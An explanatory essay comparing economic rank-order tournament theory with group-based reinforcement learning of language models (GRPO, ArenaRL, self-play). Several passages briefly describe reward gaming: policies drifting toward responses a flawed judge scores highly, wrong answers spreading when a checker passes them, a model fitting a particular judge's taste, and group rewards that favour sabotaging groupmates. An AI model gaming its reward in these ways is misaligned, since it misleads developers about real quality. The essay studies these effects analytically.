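# Why a policy competing against its own samples differs from rival contestants

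## Two kinds of contest: rival workers and samples from one model

A rank-order tournament rewards people for finishing ahead of others, whatever the margin. Promotions, sales prizes and the purses in professional sport work more or less this way. Economists have a well-developed theory of such contests, which predicts how hard contestants will work for a given set of prizes, when they will harm each other's chances, and when they would do better to agree to put in less effort.

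Developers of large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, now train them in a way that looks similar. The model writes several answers to one question, a judge ranks them, and the training software makes the model more likely to write answers like those at the top. Researchers describe these methods with words such as "arena", "bracket" and "winner", which raises the question of whether the economists' results also apply. One large difference is that the workers in the economic theory are separate people with separate interests, whereas the competing answers are usually random draws from a single model.

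### Two workers and two prizes

The basic economic model comes from Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). They wanted to explain executive pay, among other things. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills haven't changed that much in a day. In their explanation, the president's salary is a prize, and much of its value to the firm comes from the effort it draws from everyone still competing for the job.

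The model has two workers, j and k. Worker j's output is

q_j = μ_j + ε_j

where μ_j is effort and ε_j is luck. (Lazear and Rosen had in mind a long investment in skill, but the mathematics is the same for effort.) Each worker draws luck separately from the same distribution, which has an average of zero. Effort has a cost C(μ), which the worker bears alone, and each further unit costs more than the one before. The firm sees output but cannot tell how much of it came from effort and how much from luck. It fixes two prizes in advance: W₁ for the worker with the larger output and W₂ for the other.

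If P is j's probability of winning, then j's expected payoff is

P·W₁ + (1 − P)·W₂ − C(μ_j)

Worker j wins when j's lead in effort, μ_j − μ_k, is larger than k's lead in luck, ε_k − ε_j. So P depends only on the gap in effort and on how the difference in luck is distributed. Let g be the density of that difference, so that g(x) measures how likely the difference is to fall close to x. A little more effort raises j's chance of winning at the rate g(μ_j − μ_k), and winning instead of losing is worth W₁ − W₂. Worker j therefore adds effort until the gain from a little more just equals its cost:

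(W₁ − W₂) g(μ_j − μ_k) = C′(μ_j)

Here C′ is the marginal cost, the cost of one more small unit of effort. Worker k faces the same condition with the letters swapped. An equilibrium is a pair of efforts from which neither worker can gain by moving alone, and since the two workers are alike, they choose the same effort in it. The gap in effort is then zero, which leaves

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) g(0)

Effort in this equation depends on the gap between the prizes and on g(0), which measures how often luck leaves the two workers nearly tied. Raising both prizes equally does not increase effort, because each worker receives the increase regardless of the result. Lazear and Rosen note that the overall level of the prizes matters only for the decision to enter the contest. Near ties matter because extra effort changes the result only when the contest is close. *Robust Tournaments* (2025), which extends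 the model to larger contests and poorly understood luck, also attributes the incentive to near ties.

For example, suppose effort μ costs μ²/2, so its marginal cost is μ. Suppose also that the winner receives 1 and the loser 0, and that each worker's luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two such draws has a standard deviation of √2 and a density at zero of 1/(2√π), or about 0.28. Equilibrium effort is therefore also about 0.28.

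Neither worker gains by leaving this point. With both at 0.28, each wins half the time and loses about 0.04 to effort, for an expected payoff of 0.46. If one worker stops trying, that worker still wins about 42% of the time, for a payoff of 0.42. A worker who goes up to 0.6 wins about 59% of the time but loses 0.18 to effort, for a payoff of 0.41. Yet if both stopped trying, each would still win half the time and lose nothing to effort, for a payoff of 0.50. The contest therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the workers cannot agree to stop trying.

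Doubling the prize gap in this example doubles effort to 0.56. Doubling the standard deviation of luck instead halves effort to 0.14, because close finishes become rarer. The firm should still not remove luck entirely. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula gives an effort of 2.8, which costs about 4, far more than the prize is worth. A worker facing a rival who tried that hard would give up, so this level of effort is not an equilibrium. Lazear and Rosen find more generally that a contest of this kind needs substantial chance before both workers will settle on a steady level of effort.

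A firm could instead pay for output directly. If each unit of output is worth V to the firm, a piece rate of V per unit leads workers to the efficient effort, where marginal cost equals V. Lazear and Rosen show that competition between firms pushes the prize gap to the level that produces the same effort, as long as workers do not mind risk. In the example above with V = 1, the gap is about 3.5, with a winning prize of roughly 2.8 and a losing prize of about −0.8, which means the loser pays the firm. Lazear and Rosen interpret this as each worker posting a bond and then gambling on it. Because both schemes can produce the same effort, the case for tournaments is mostly practical. Ranking two people is often cheaper than measuring what each produced, and a comparison cancels any disturbance that affects both equally, such as a bad year for the firm or a supervisor who marks everyone harshly.

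This result depends on several assumptions. Lazear and Rosen specify that contestants do not communicate or collude. Each worker's effort raises only that worker's own output, so the model excludes sabotage, which Lazear studied in later research. Workers also choose their average output but not its variance, so they cannot take extra risk on purpose.

### How a model learns from comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to each of the many possible responses to a prompt. Researchers call the rule that assigns these probabilities a policy. A sample is one response drawn according to those probabilities. Two samples for the same prompt usually differ because they are drawn at random. The judge, which can be a person, another model or an automatic test, decides which response is better.

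In a training step, the policy generates a group of samples for a prompt. The judge scores or compares them, and the training software converts the results into an advantage for each sample, a number that measures how much better or worse it did than the group. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make samples with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

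The usual technique for that last adjustment is the policy gradient. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces it to the product of two quantities, the direction to move the parameters to make a given response more likely and a number for how good the response was. A large positive number means a long step in that direction, and a negative number means a step the opposite way. Because all responses depend on the same parameters, a step that favours one answer will generally also change the chances of similar, unsampled answers.

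Raw scores work poorly as multipliers because they make the update noisy. If the judge gives four responses 9, 6, 5 and 4 out of ten, every score is positive, so the raw update pushes towards all four, including the worst, and the stronger pushes outweigh the weaker ones only over many samples. To reduce this noise, the software first subtracts a baseline, a typical score for the prompt. Lambert explains that a baseline that does not depend on the response being scored makes the update much steadier without changing its average direction.

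Where the baseline should come from is a practical question. Proximal policy optimisation, the method behind many early chatbots, trains a second model, often about as large as the policy, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO. It drops the second model and uses the group's own average score. The advantage of sample i is

A_i = (r_i − average of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

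where r_i is the reward, here the judge's score. The original experiments drew 64 responses per question. Methods of this family have since become the default for training language models by reinforcement learning, according to Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*.

For the scores 9, 6, 5 and 4, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.87. The response that scored 9 gets an advantage of 1.60. The response that scored 6 gets zero, so training neither reinforces nor discourages it. The responses that scored 5 and 4 get −0.53 and −1.07.

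A judge only approximates what the developers want, so a policy that changes enough in pursuit of high scores may produce high-scoring responses that nobody likes. Developers therefore often keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference policy, and penalize the policy for drifting away from it. This KL penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, multiplied by a coefficient, β.

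If a prompt has two possible answers, each with a probability of 50% under the reference policy, and training moves the policy to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04, which makes the penalty about 0.015, too small to restrain the policy much. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where GRPO settles, and they suggest that with a β like 0.04 the final policy may mostly reflect the rewards and only weakly the reference. Lambert adds that many developers now train reasoning models without the penalty.

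### Scores and ranks

In Lazear and Rosen's tournaments, prizes depend only on the order in which contestants rank. GRPO also compares samples within a group, but when a judge scores them, every advantage depends on how far apart the scores are, so it isn't a tournament in the economists' sense. To make it one, the developer has to replace each score with a rank before computing the advantages.

For the same four responses, let the ranks pay 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and then apply the GRPO formula to those payments.

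| Response | Judge's score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1.60 | 1.34 |
| B | 6 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| C | 5 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| D | 4 | −1.07 | −1.34 |

Response B comes second out of four under ranking, so training makes it more likely, but its advantage under scoring is zero because A's high score raises the average to B's level. If A had scored 7, the four scores would have been evenly spaced and the two columns would have matched exactly. If A had scored 10, B's advantage under scoring would have been negative, even though B had not changed.

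The distinction disappears when a group has only two samples. Vojnovic and Yun point out that dividing by the standard deviation then removes the margin, so the better response gets +1 and the worse one −1 however close they were. GRPO on pairs therefore gives fixed values to the winner and the loser, like the prizes in Lazear and Rosen's firm.

How many responses the judge sees at once is a separate choice. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which trains a policy with a language model as judge, distinguishes pointwise judging of one response, pairwise judging of two, and listwise judging of a longer set. Pointwise judgments can still be used to rank responses, as in the table, and averaging a response's pairwise results over all its matches can produce something like a score.

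### Tournaments inside one group

Several recent methods run actual tournaments. The clearest example is *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026), a paper from researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba and its mapping service Amap. The method trains models to act as agents on open-ended jobs, such as planning a trip, that have no answer key. Each sample is a whole attempt, made up of the model's reasoning, its calls to search and navigation tools, and its final answer.

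The researchers object that separate scores stop distinguishing between attempts as the policy improves. The attempts become more alike, and the judge gives nearly all of them between 0.8 and 0.9. When the researchers had the judge score the same attempts repeatedly, its scores varied by about as much as the attempts differed from one another. GRPO then magnifies these small differences by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts score 0.86, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.84, the top one receives an advantage of about 1.41 for a lead of 0.01, which may be only noise in the judge's scoring.

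Zhang and colleagues call this discriminative collapse and propose ranking as the solution. But ranks also ignore how narrow a lead was, so an attempt that wins by a tiny margin still gets the full first prize. Ranking helps only if the judge orders two attempts side by side more reliably than it marks each one alone, and Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier research for the claim that it does. They also show the judge each pair twice, in opposite orders, and add up the two sets of marks so that any bias towards whichever attempt comes first cancels out.

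Comparing every attempt with every other takes a lot of computation, so the paper tests five formats borrowed from sport and games. The table shows how many pairings each format needs for a group of eight attempts, along with the trained model's win rate. The win rate is how often judges preferred the model's travel plans to a fixed set of plans from strong commercial models, excluding ties. Before this stage of training, it was 16.4%.

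| Format | How it ranks eight attempts | Pairings | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | Every attempt meets every other | 28 | 32.9% |
| Seeded single elimination | A first round of comparisons sets the seeds, then losers drop out of a bracket | 14 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination | Random starting pairs; an attempt drops out after two defeats | 14 | 30.2% |
| Swiss system | Attempts with equal records meet for a fixed number of rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
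| Anchor-based | Seven attempts each meet one reference attempt | 7 | 27.8% |

The reference attempt in the anchor-based format also comes from the policy, which generates it by always choosing the most probable next word. The single-elimination format uses the same attempt to set the seeds, so that two strong attempts don't meet in the first round. Seeded elimination came within half a point of the full round-robin with half the comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues adopted it.

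After the tournament produces a ranking, the rewards are evenly spaced from 1 for first place to 0 for last. Economists would call this a prize schedule, the list of rewards attached to each rank. The software then standardises the rewards within the group, as in GRPO, and keeps a KL penalty.

With groups of sixteen, the win rate on travel planning rose to 41.8%, compared with 16.4% for GRPO with separate scores. The gap probably overstates what ranking alone contributes, because the judge read each attempt's reasoning and tool use in the tournament but only the final answer in the scoring runs. One of the two judges in the final evaluation was also the judge from training. This raises the concern that the model merely learned that judge's preferences, but Zhang and colleagues report that human evaluators agreed with the model judges 73.9% of the time.

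Other papers besides *ArenaRL* also make a policy's samples compete with each other. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs repeated knockout rounds among eight samples of a research report and adds up the points. *RankBuffer* (2026) keeps a ranking of earlier responses and places each new sample in it, so the judge does not have to start afresh with every group. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which concerns software-writing agents, the policy also judges its own attempts. It compares only pairs that both passed or both failed an automatic test, so the test still determines which attempts worked.

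A policy competing against its own samples has much in common with a labour contest, including prizes, ranks, winners, losers and a judge who is sometimes wrong. Gao and colleagues show that when a sample's reward depends on the rest of its group, GRPO on average favours responses that raise their own reward and, with a smaller weight, responses that lower the rewards of their groupmates. They describe the result as a zero-sum tournament in which groupmates are rivals. To readers who know the economics of contests, this will look like an incentive to sabotage.

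Statisticians had long used tournament-like designs to find the best of several populations by comparing samples from them. Lazear and Rosen set that work aside as no help with incentives, because prizes cannot change samples from a fixed population. Prizes cannot change the samples in AI training either, since each is already complete when the judge sees it, but every round of prizes changes the policy that produces the next group. Tournament theory assumes contestants who choose their effort, bear the burden of it themselves and look after their own interests. Which of its predictions about effort, sabotage, free-riding and collusion still hold when the contestants are draws from one policy, and prizes can act only by changing the probabilities of future draws?

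## What makes something a contestant

In the economic model, effort rises with the prize gap because each worker weighs a better chance of winning against the cost of trying harder. This takes a good deal for granted about the worker, most of it so obvious for people that economists rarely spell it out. For a comparison with AI training, it helps to define a contestant by four features:

- It has a payoff of its own, so a win for the rival is not a win for it.
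- It has a choice of its own, and can change its action while the rival's action stays the same.
- It has an identity that lasts beyond the match, so something remains afterwards to receive the prize and perhaps to compete again.
- It may have a means of affecting the rival's performance.

The last feature is optional. Lazear and Rosen's workers cannot affect each other's output, and they choose their effort before they know whom they will face. They don't strictly need a rival, since Lazear and Rosen point out that a firm could create the same incentive by paying the higher wage to anyone whose output exceeds a fixed standard. A contestant does need a payoff and a choice, because without them it could not weigh the prize against the effort.

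A lasting identity matters most when contestants meet repeatedly. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses a population of separate learning programs that play the prisoner's dilemma. A player that cooperates loses c and gives its partner b. Partners stay together if both cooperate, and otherwise each draws a new partner. Over two rounds, the net incentive to cooperate is b × V − 2c, where V is the variance across the population in how often the programs cooperate. If V is zero, keeping a cooperative partner has no benefit, because a new partner would be just as cooperative, and the whole population ends up defecting. V is always zero for samples from one policy, because they all have the same probability of cooperating.

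### Testing a sample

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as averaging the updates from all the samples in a group and applying the result to the one set of parameters that generated them.

A sample therefore keeps no benefit from scoring higher than the others. In the earlier example, response A's advantage of 1.60 and response D's −1.07 both contribute to updating the same parameters. The next group is sampled from the updated policy, and no response in it descends from A rather than from D.

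A sample also has no separate choice to make. All the samples are drawn independently from the same probabilities, so changing those probabilities for one draw changes them for every draw. One sample cannot alter another's text, but its score can alter another's advantage, which matters for the later question of sabotage.

Researchers who model preference training as a game differ in what they treat as the players. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes a game in which each player is a whole policy whose objective is to maximise the chance that its response is preferred to the other policy's. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also starts with two players, but uses the structure of the problem to derive an algorithm with only one, which removes the need to train an adversary.

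### Self-play and self-competition

People who build game-playing programs have long described a policy as its own opponent, but their usual term for this, "self-play", covers quite different arrangements. Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt (2023) tried to distinguish them in *Beyond Games*, a review of 129 articles that apply the kind of search behind the Go program AlphaGo to problems other than games. In Go, the opponent determines both which positions the learner faces, by making every other move, and whether the learner wins. Kemmerling and colleagues reserve "self-play" for training in which a version of the policy does both.

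A program that plans delivery routes has no opponent. Its developers can still reward it for beating its own earlier results, in which case only the reward depends on a comparison. Kemmerling and colleagues call this self-competition, a term they take from *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022), in which Mandhane and colleagues rewarded a video-compression program for improving on a running average of its past performance.

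An earlier example, from *Ranked Reward* (Laterre et al., 2018), was called self-play. The program's "opponent" is a threshold computed from its own recent scores, such as their 75th percentile. A new solution earns +1 if it scores above the threshold and −1 if it scores below. The software breaks ties at random, because otherwise the program could keep collecting positive rewards without improving.

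Group training of language models, as in GRPO, counts as self-competition because no response changes the prompt another has to answer, although it compares samples with other current samples rather than past ones. *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* (2023) likens self-competition to self-critical training, which reinforces an attempt if it beats the one the policy produces by always taking the most probable step. GRPO's group average is a similar baseline.

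### Four harder cases

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go by playing both black and white. Within a game, each side has its own payoff, can respond to the current position, and can make the other side's position worse. The two sides are contestants only for that game, because both results train the same network, which then plays both sides of the next one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that in a symmetric game like this, one policy can serve both players if the software rearranges the input, so standard single-agent training methods work.

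A model trained against an older, frozen version of itself has an opponent that lasts but has nothing at stake, because losing does not change it. The frozen version also cannot adapt, so it is Lazear and Rosen's fixed standard again, with a single contestant trying to beat it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in the training of Beam, a large open-weight language model, where a judge compared each new answer with a stored answer from another model. The difficulty depended on which model supplied the stored answers. When those answers were too weak, Beam's rewards started near their maximum and left little to learn from, much as a worker certain to win has little reason to try harder.

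Two separately trained models in a duel have all three required features. Kemmerling and colleagues found one article that used this design, with two independent policies continually competing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows in a small example how much changes when the opponent also learns. One learner controls a number x and receives xy, while the other controls y and receives −xy. Each repeatedly adjusts its own number to raise its own payoff. Starting from x = y = 1, with a step size of 0.1, the pair spirals slowly away from the equilibrium at zero. After 200 steps, its distance from zero has grown from 1.4 to 3.8, and smaller steps would only slow the drift. A single learner that climbs one fixed, smooth objective cannot circle like this.

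The last case is one model in two roles with different rewards. Suppose it writes exam questions and is rewarded when they go unanswered, and it also answers them and is rewarded for correct answers. The number of models does not settle whether these roles are contestants. In the example with x and y, storing both numbers in one file would not change the arithmetic, and there would still be two contestants. But if x and y had to be the same number, one payoff would push it up as much as the other pushed it down, so it would never move.

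A language model falls between these extremes. An instruction in the prompt can make it behave very differently in each role, but both roles use the same parameters. The roles are contestants to the extent that training can change the model's behaviour in one without changing it in the other. In the games Kemmerling and colleagues reviewed where the two sides had different moves available, developers avoided the problem of shared parameters by training two networks.

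| | Own payoff | Own choice | Lasts beyond the match | Can affect the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in a firm | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some jobs |
| Sample in a group | No | No | No | Only its advantage |
| One colour in Go self-play | During the game | During the game | No | Yes |
| Older frozen version | No | No | Yes, unchanged | In a shared game |
| Separately trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes | In a shared game |
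| One of a model's two roles | Yes | Partly | Partly | Depends on the task |

### Kinds of response as the contestants

A defender of the contest analogy can reply that the contestants are kinds of response rather than individual samples. A policy might solve a mathematics problem by a careful derivation, a shortcut or a guess. These kinds of response exist before any particular group of samples and remain after it. They also compete for probability, which is scarce because their probabilities must add up to one. Rad and colleagues take this view when they describe GRPO as a form of natural selection.

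The idea has a precise basis in evolutionary game theory, which studies how the mix of types in a population changes. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, explain the link. If every individual in a population always does the same thing, picking an individual at random is equivalent to sampling an action from a policy with matching probabilities. One learning policy can therefore stand for a whole population whose members learn nothing. The standard model of such a population is the replicator equation:

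rate of change of p_i = p_i × (f_i − f̄)

Here p_i is the share of type i, f_i is its fitness and f̄ is the average fitness of the population. A type's share grows when its fitness is above the average and shrinks when it is below.

For example, suppose the judge gives derivations an average score of 0.9, shortcuts 0.6 and guesses 0.2, and we treat these scores as fitness. The policy starts with 10% derivations, 40% shortcuts and 50% guesses.

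| Time | Derivation | Shortcut | Guess | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 31% | 50% | 19% | 0.62 |
| 5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.72 |
| 10 | 83% | 17% | under 1% | 0.85 |

Shortcuts spread at first because they score above the average, which the many guesses keep low. Once derivations raise the average above 0.6, shortcuts decline, although their own score hasn't changed.

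Ordinary policy-gradient training follows this equation only loosely. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) show that the usual update includes an extra factor of the response's current probability, because common responses are sampled more often and so are reinforced more. At the start of the example, the share of derivations grows at 47% per unit of time under the replicator equation, and the share of shortcuts at 17%. With the extra factor, the rates are about 7% and 9%, so the shortcut initially spreads faster than the better method. Hennes and colleagues recover the replicator form with a one-line change to the algorithm.

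Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that, in a simple model where the kinds of response and their scores are fixed, the best kind still wins in the long run. They also prove that if two kinds are equally good, the one that starts out more common pulls further ahead, whereas under the replicator equation their ratio would stay constant. Rad and colleagues find the same advantage for the more common kind in their model of GRPO.

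Barzdukas and colleagues also produced this kind of selection in a small language model. They first trained it to answer about half the time as "Alice" and half as "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, with no reward for using either name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B, even though the questions under the two labels were identical. The experiment shows that training can select a whole pattern of behaviour as a unit, but the researchers had built in the two patterns, and patterns that arise naturally may be much less distinct.

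The evidence from Beam is closer to ordinary practice. Reflection AI used a replicator-type equation to forecast how behaviours would spread, based on how common each was before reinforcement learning and how much its reward exceeded that of the alternatives. The equation correctly predicted whether unwanted habits would grow or shrink under different reward functions. A related equation for the reward itself, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. A forecast based on the best results the starting model could reach in several tries had a correlation of only 0.46.

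Fitness here means whatever the judge rewards. Rad and colleagues calculated that wrong answers should take over once a checker passes them more often than correct ones. When they trained a model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the rewards, its accuracy began to fall at about the point they had predicted.

A response's fitness can also depend on which other responses are common, as when a judge compares the policy's samples in pairs. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) gives the replicator equation for this case, in which one mix of strategies plays against itself. If the judge's preferences are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, the mix may never settle, so a single policy can keep changing somewhat as two rivals do. Garrido-Merchán simulated rock-paper-scissors with starting shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, and the shares kept cycling while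 the average payoff stayed at zero.

A kind of response has a payoff of sorts in its growing share, it lasts from one group to the next, and it shrinks its rivals' shares by raising the average. This part of the contest analogy holds, and it explains why success is relative and why a mediocre response can spread for a while. But a kind of response cannot make choices. A derivation cannot become more careful because the prize has gone up, since a more careful derivation would be a different kind of response. The policy must already produce that kind occasionally before training can make it common. In Rad and colleagues' model, a kind that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

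This objection is weaker than it looks, because selection can sometimes stand in for choice. In the hawk-dove game from biology, as Garrido-Merchán presents it, animals meet in pairs over a resource worth 2. Two doves share it and get 1 each. A hawk takes all of it from a dove. Two hawks fight, and each ends up with −1 after injuries. Replicator dynamics lead to a population of half hawks and half doves with an average payoff of 0.5, while a population of only doves would average 1. The animals don't choose their strategies, but the same mix is also an equilibrium for players who reason about their choices. Part of the prize is wasted, as in many contests.

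The result depends on injuries from fighting, which fall on hawks in particular and limit how far they spread. In AI training, a response spreads according to its reward, so a drawback limits its spread only if the developer subtracts a penalty for it from the reward or it lowers the judge's score. The analogy therefore depends more on whether anything in training takes the place of the worker's private burden of effort than on the absence of a deliberate chooser.

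### Choosing people and choosing responses

Firms also use contests to find out who is good at a job. In Lazear and Rosen's model, the random term ε can represent lasting ability that takes years to become visible, in which case a win is evidence of ability. With the normal distribution from the earlier example and equal effort, the winner's ε averages 0.56 and the loser's −0.56. If ε is entirely ability, the firm can expect the winner to produce about 1.13 units more than the loser next year as well. If ε is entirely luck, redrawn each year, the expected difference next year is zero. Lazear and Rosen note that in a series of contests, other firms would compete to hire the known winners.

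When one sample beats another, that doesn't show that one contestant is more able, because both samples came from the same policy. The winning response may well be better, and it stays better if the developer saves it. Suppose the judge's scores vary as much as the workers' luck did. If the judge makes no mistakes, the winning response is on average 1.13 better than the losing one. If half the variance in the scores is judge error, the expected gap in true quality falls to 0.56. Training uses the result to make responses like the winner more likely, which can improve the policy without identifying any part of it as more talented than the rest.

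The closest equivalent of a promotion is the choice between saved versions of a model. Kemmerling and colleagues describe developers who test the current policy against the previous best on a set of problems and keep the winner. The policy learns nothing from this match, but the winner persists, and its ability will carry over to later problems. Even then, there may be no best version. Garrido-Merchán applied a standard ranking method for trained policies to three strategies. When one strategy beat both others, it received nearly all the weight, but when the three beat each other in a cycle, each received exactly a third.

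## Why a policy always ties with itself, and how it still learns

One kind of response can become more common in a policy's output, as derivations did at the expense of guesses in the earlier example, but the policy's win rate against itself can't rise. When a judge compares two responses from the same policy, each has an even chance of winning, however good or bad the policy is. The policy can still learn from these comparisons because the training software calculates each update as though the opponent were going to stay the same.

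### Why the win rate is exactly one half

Let P(y ≻ y′) be the probability that the judge prefers response y to response y′, with a tie counting as half a win for each. Every comparison hands out exactly one win, so

P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* defines the win rate of one policy against another as the average of this probability when y comes from the first policy and y′ from the second. Write it as W(π, π′). Averaging the equation above over both draws gives

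W(π, π′) + W(π′, π) = 1

If the two policies are the same, the two terms are the same number, so each must be one half.

The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the judge, so the result also holds for a judge that picks at random or has circular preferences. If the judge favors whichever response it reads first, that response wins more than half the time, but each copy of the policy still wins half as long as the software assigns the positions at random.

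Larger groups have the same property. If four ranked responses earn 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, their average is one half whether the responses are excellent or useless.

### A step against a frozen opponent

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a good one and a bad one, and the judge always prefers the good one. One copy of the policy gives the good response with probability p, the other with probability q. The first copy wins outright when it gives the good response and the other gives the bad one, which happens with probability p(1 − q). When both give the same response, the judge in effect tosses a coin. The first copy's win rate is therefore

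p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + (p − q)/2

The slope of this win rate in p is 1/2 and its slope in q is −1/2. If both copies give the good response 30% of the time, each wins half the time. If the first copy raises its rate to 40%, it wins 55% of the time. If the second copy then does the same, the first copy's win rate returns to 50%, although both now give the good response more often.

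The same cancellation occurs with any number of responses. A policy's win rate against itself is one half at every setting of its parameters, so changing both copies together does not affect it. The slope with respect to one copy's parameters must therefore offset the slope with respect to the other's. Training avoids this cancellation by using only one of the two slopes. It holds the other copy's probabilities fixed for one update, then replaces that copy with the new policy.

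The policy learns from the difference between its own responses. Count a tie as half a win. When the policy gives the good response 30% of the time, that response has an 85% win rate against a random response from the policy, because it always beats the bad response and ties with itself. The bad response has a win rate of only 35%. Weighted by how often the policy gives each response, these win rates average 50%, so the policy ties with itself. The update still moves probability towards the good response because its win rate is higher.

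Training usually uses both responses in a pair. GRPO gives the winner an advantage of +1 and the loser −1. When one response is good and the other bad, this makes the good one more likely and the bad one less likely, and both changes raise p. If the software instead credited both responses with the first copy's result, it would reinforce both whenever the first copy won and discourage both whenever it lost. Since the good response is as likely to come from one copy as from the other, these updates would cancel on average and the policy would not improve.

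Here, each copy gains by raising its own chance of giving the good response, and a single set of parameters can do this for both. The two copies therefore do not work against each other, unlike the two learners in the earlier example with payoffs xy and −xy.

GRPO with groups of two fits this description exactly. Vojnovic and Yun show that, apart from the KL penalty and a cap on the size of each step, its objective is

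2 × (win rate of the new policy against the old policy) − 1

The old policy generated the samples and stays fixed while the software adjusts the new one. This matches the preference part of Nash learning from human feedback, a method explicitly designed to solve a game between two policies. For a question with two possible answers, the objective reduces to the new policy's probability of the better answer minus the old policy's, multiplied by the judge's margin. The margin is how much more often the judge prefers the better answer than the worse one. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.4 for a judge who is right 70% of the time. A noisier judge therefore makes the slope shallower, but the slope reverses only if the judge is wrong more often than right.

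Vojnovic and Yun find that, for very large groups, the objective becomes the new policy's average score minus the old policy's, divided by the standard deviation of the old policy's scores. The two policies are identical at the start of an update, so the objective is zero for groups of any size. Only its slope determines the direction of the update.

Lazear and Rosen's workers also treat their opponent's effort as fixed when they decide how hard to try. In the earlier numerical example, a worker who raises effort by 0.1 above the equilibrium wins about 53% of the time, but loses that advantage if the other worker does the same.

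A worker has to take the rival's effort as given, because neither worker can choose for the other. In training, one set of parameters controls both copies, and the developer chooses to hold one of them still. When both workers try harder or both copies improve, each side still wins half the time, but the workers have only spent more effort, while the developer has a better policy. A worker also stops adding effort when any more would not be worth it. In the example, the slope in p stays at 1/2 until p reaches 1, so any earlier stopping point has to come from something outside the contest, such as a KL penalty.

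### Moving both copies at once

Some researchers do let both copies change. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) wanted to train programs that cooperate in games like the repeated prisoner's dilemma without letting others exploit them. They trained an agent against a "detective", an opponent that approximates the best reply to whatever the agent does. They also trained the agent against itself, following the slope of one copy's payoff with respect to the parameters of both copies.

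Their proof starts with a symmetric game, in which both players have the same moves, payoffs and starting positions. If both players use the same policy, swapping them changes nothing, so each has the same expected payoff, which is half the pair's total. Changing both copies together to raise one copy's payoff therefore means raising the total, as if the players shared all their rewards. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the total is always zero, so its slope is also zero. A preference contest is zero-sum if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, so this kind of training would never change the policy.

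One round of the prisoner's dilemma shows why anyone would want to move both copies. In the version Aghajohari and colleagues use, two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each. A lone defector gets 0 and the partner gets −3. If the copies cooperate with probabilities x and y, the first copy's expected payoff is

−2 − x + 2y

The slope is −1 when the other copy is frozen, so training leads to defection. When both copies move, the slope is −1 + 2 = +1, so training leads to cooperation. In the preference contest, the two slopes were 1/2 and −1/2, which sum to zero.

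Experiments showed the same effect. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, Aghajohari and colleagues found that agents trained partly through self-play learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Agents trained only against the detective learned to defect first and copy afterwards, so two of them playing each other would keep defecting. In the Coin Game, where two players on a small grid can pick up each other's coins, the agents with self-play scored 0.33 against themselves, close to the 0.34 scored by players who always cooperate.

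Freezing the opponent therefore suits some games and not others. It can hide a joint gain, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Sharing rewards can recover that gain and may also remedy sabotage, but a pure preference contest has no joint gain to find. Developers want to improve the quality of the responses, which the players' combined payoff does not measure.

### Why one player is enough

Beating a frozen copy of the current policy at every step does not guarantee that the policy improves overall. If the judge's preferences are circular, the policy could keep beating its predecessor and eventually return to where it began. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds even when preferences are circular.

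Preferences range from −1, where a response always loses, to +1, where it always wins, with 0 for an even match. They are antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the two responses changes only the sign. The goal is a minimax winner, a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half the time. One always exists, even when no single response beats all the others. When a consistent score explains the judge's preferences, the minimax winner is the policy with the best score.

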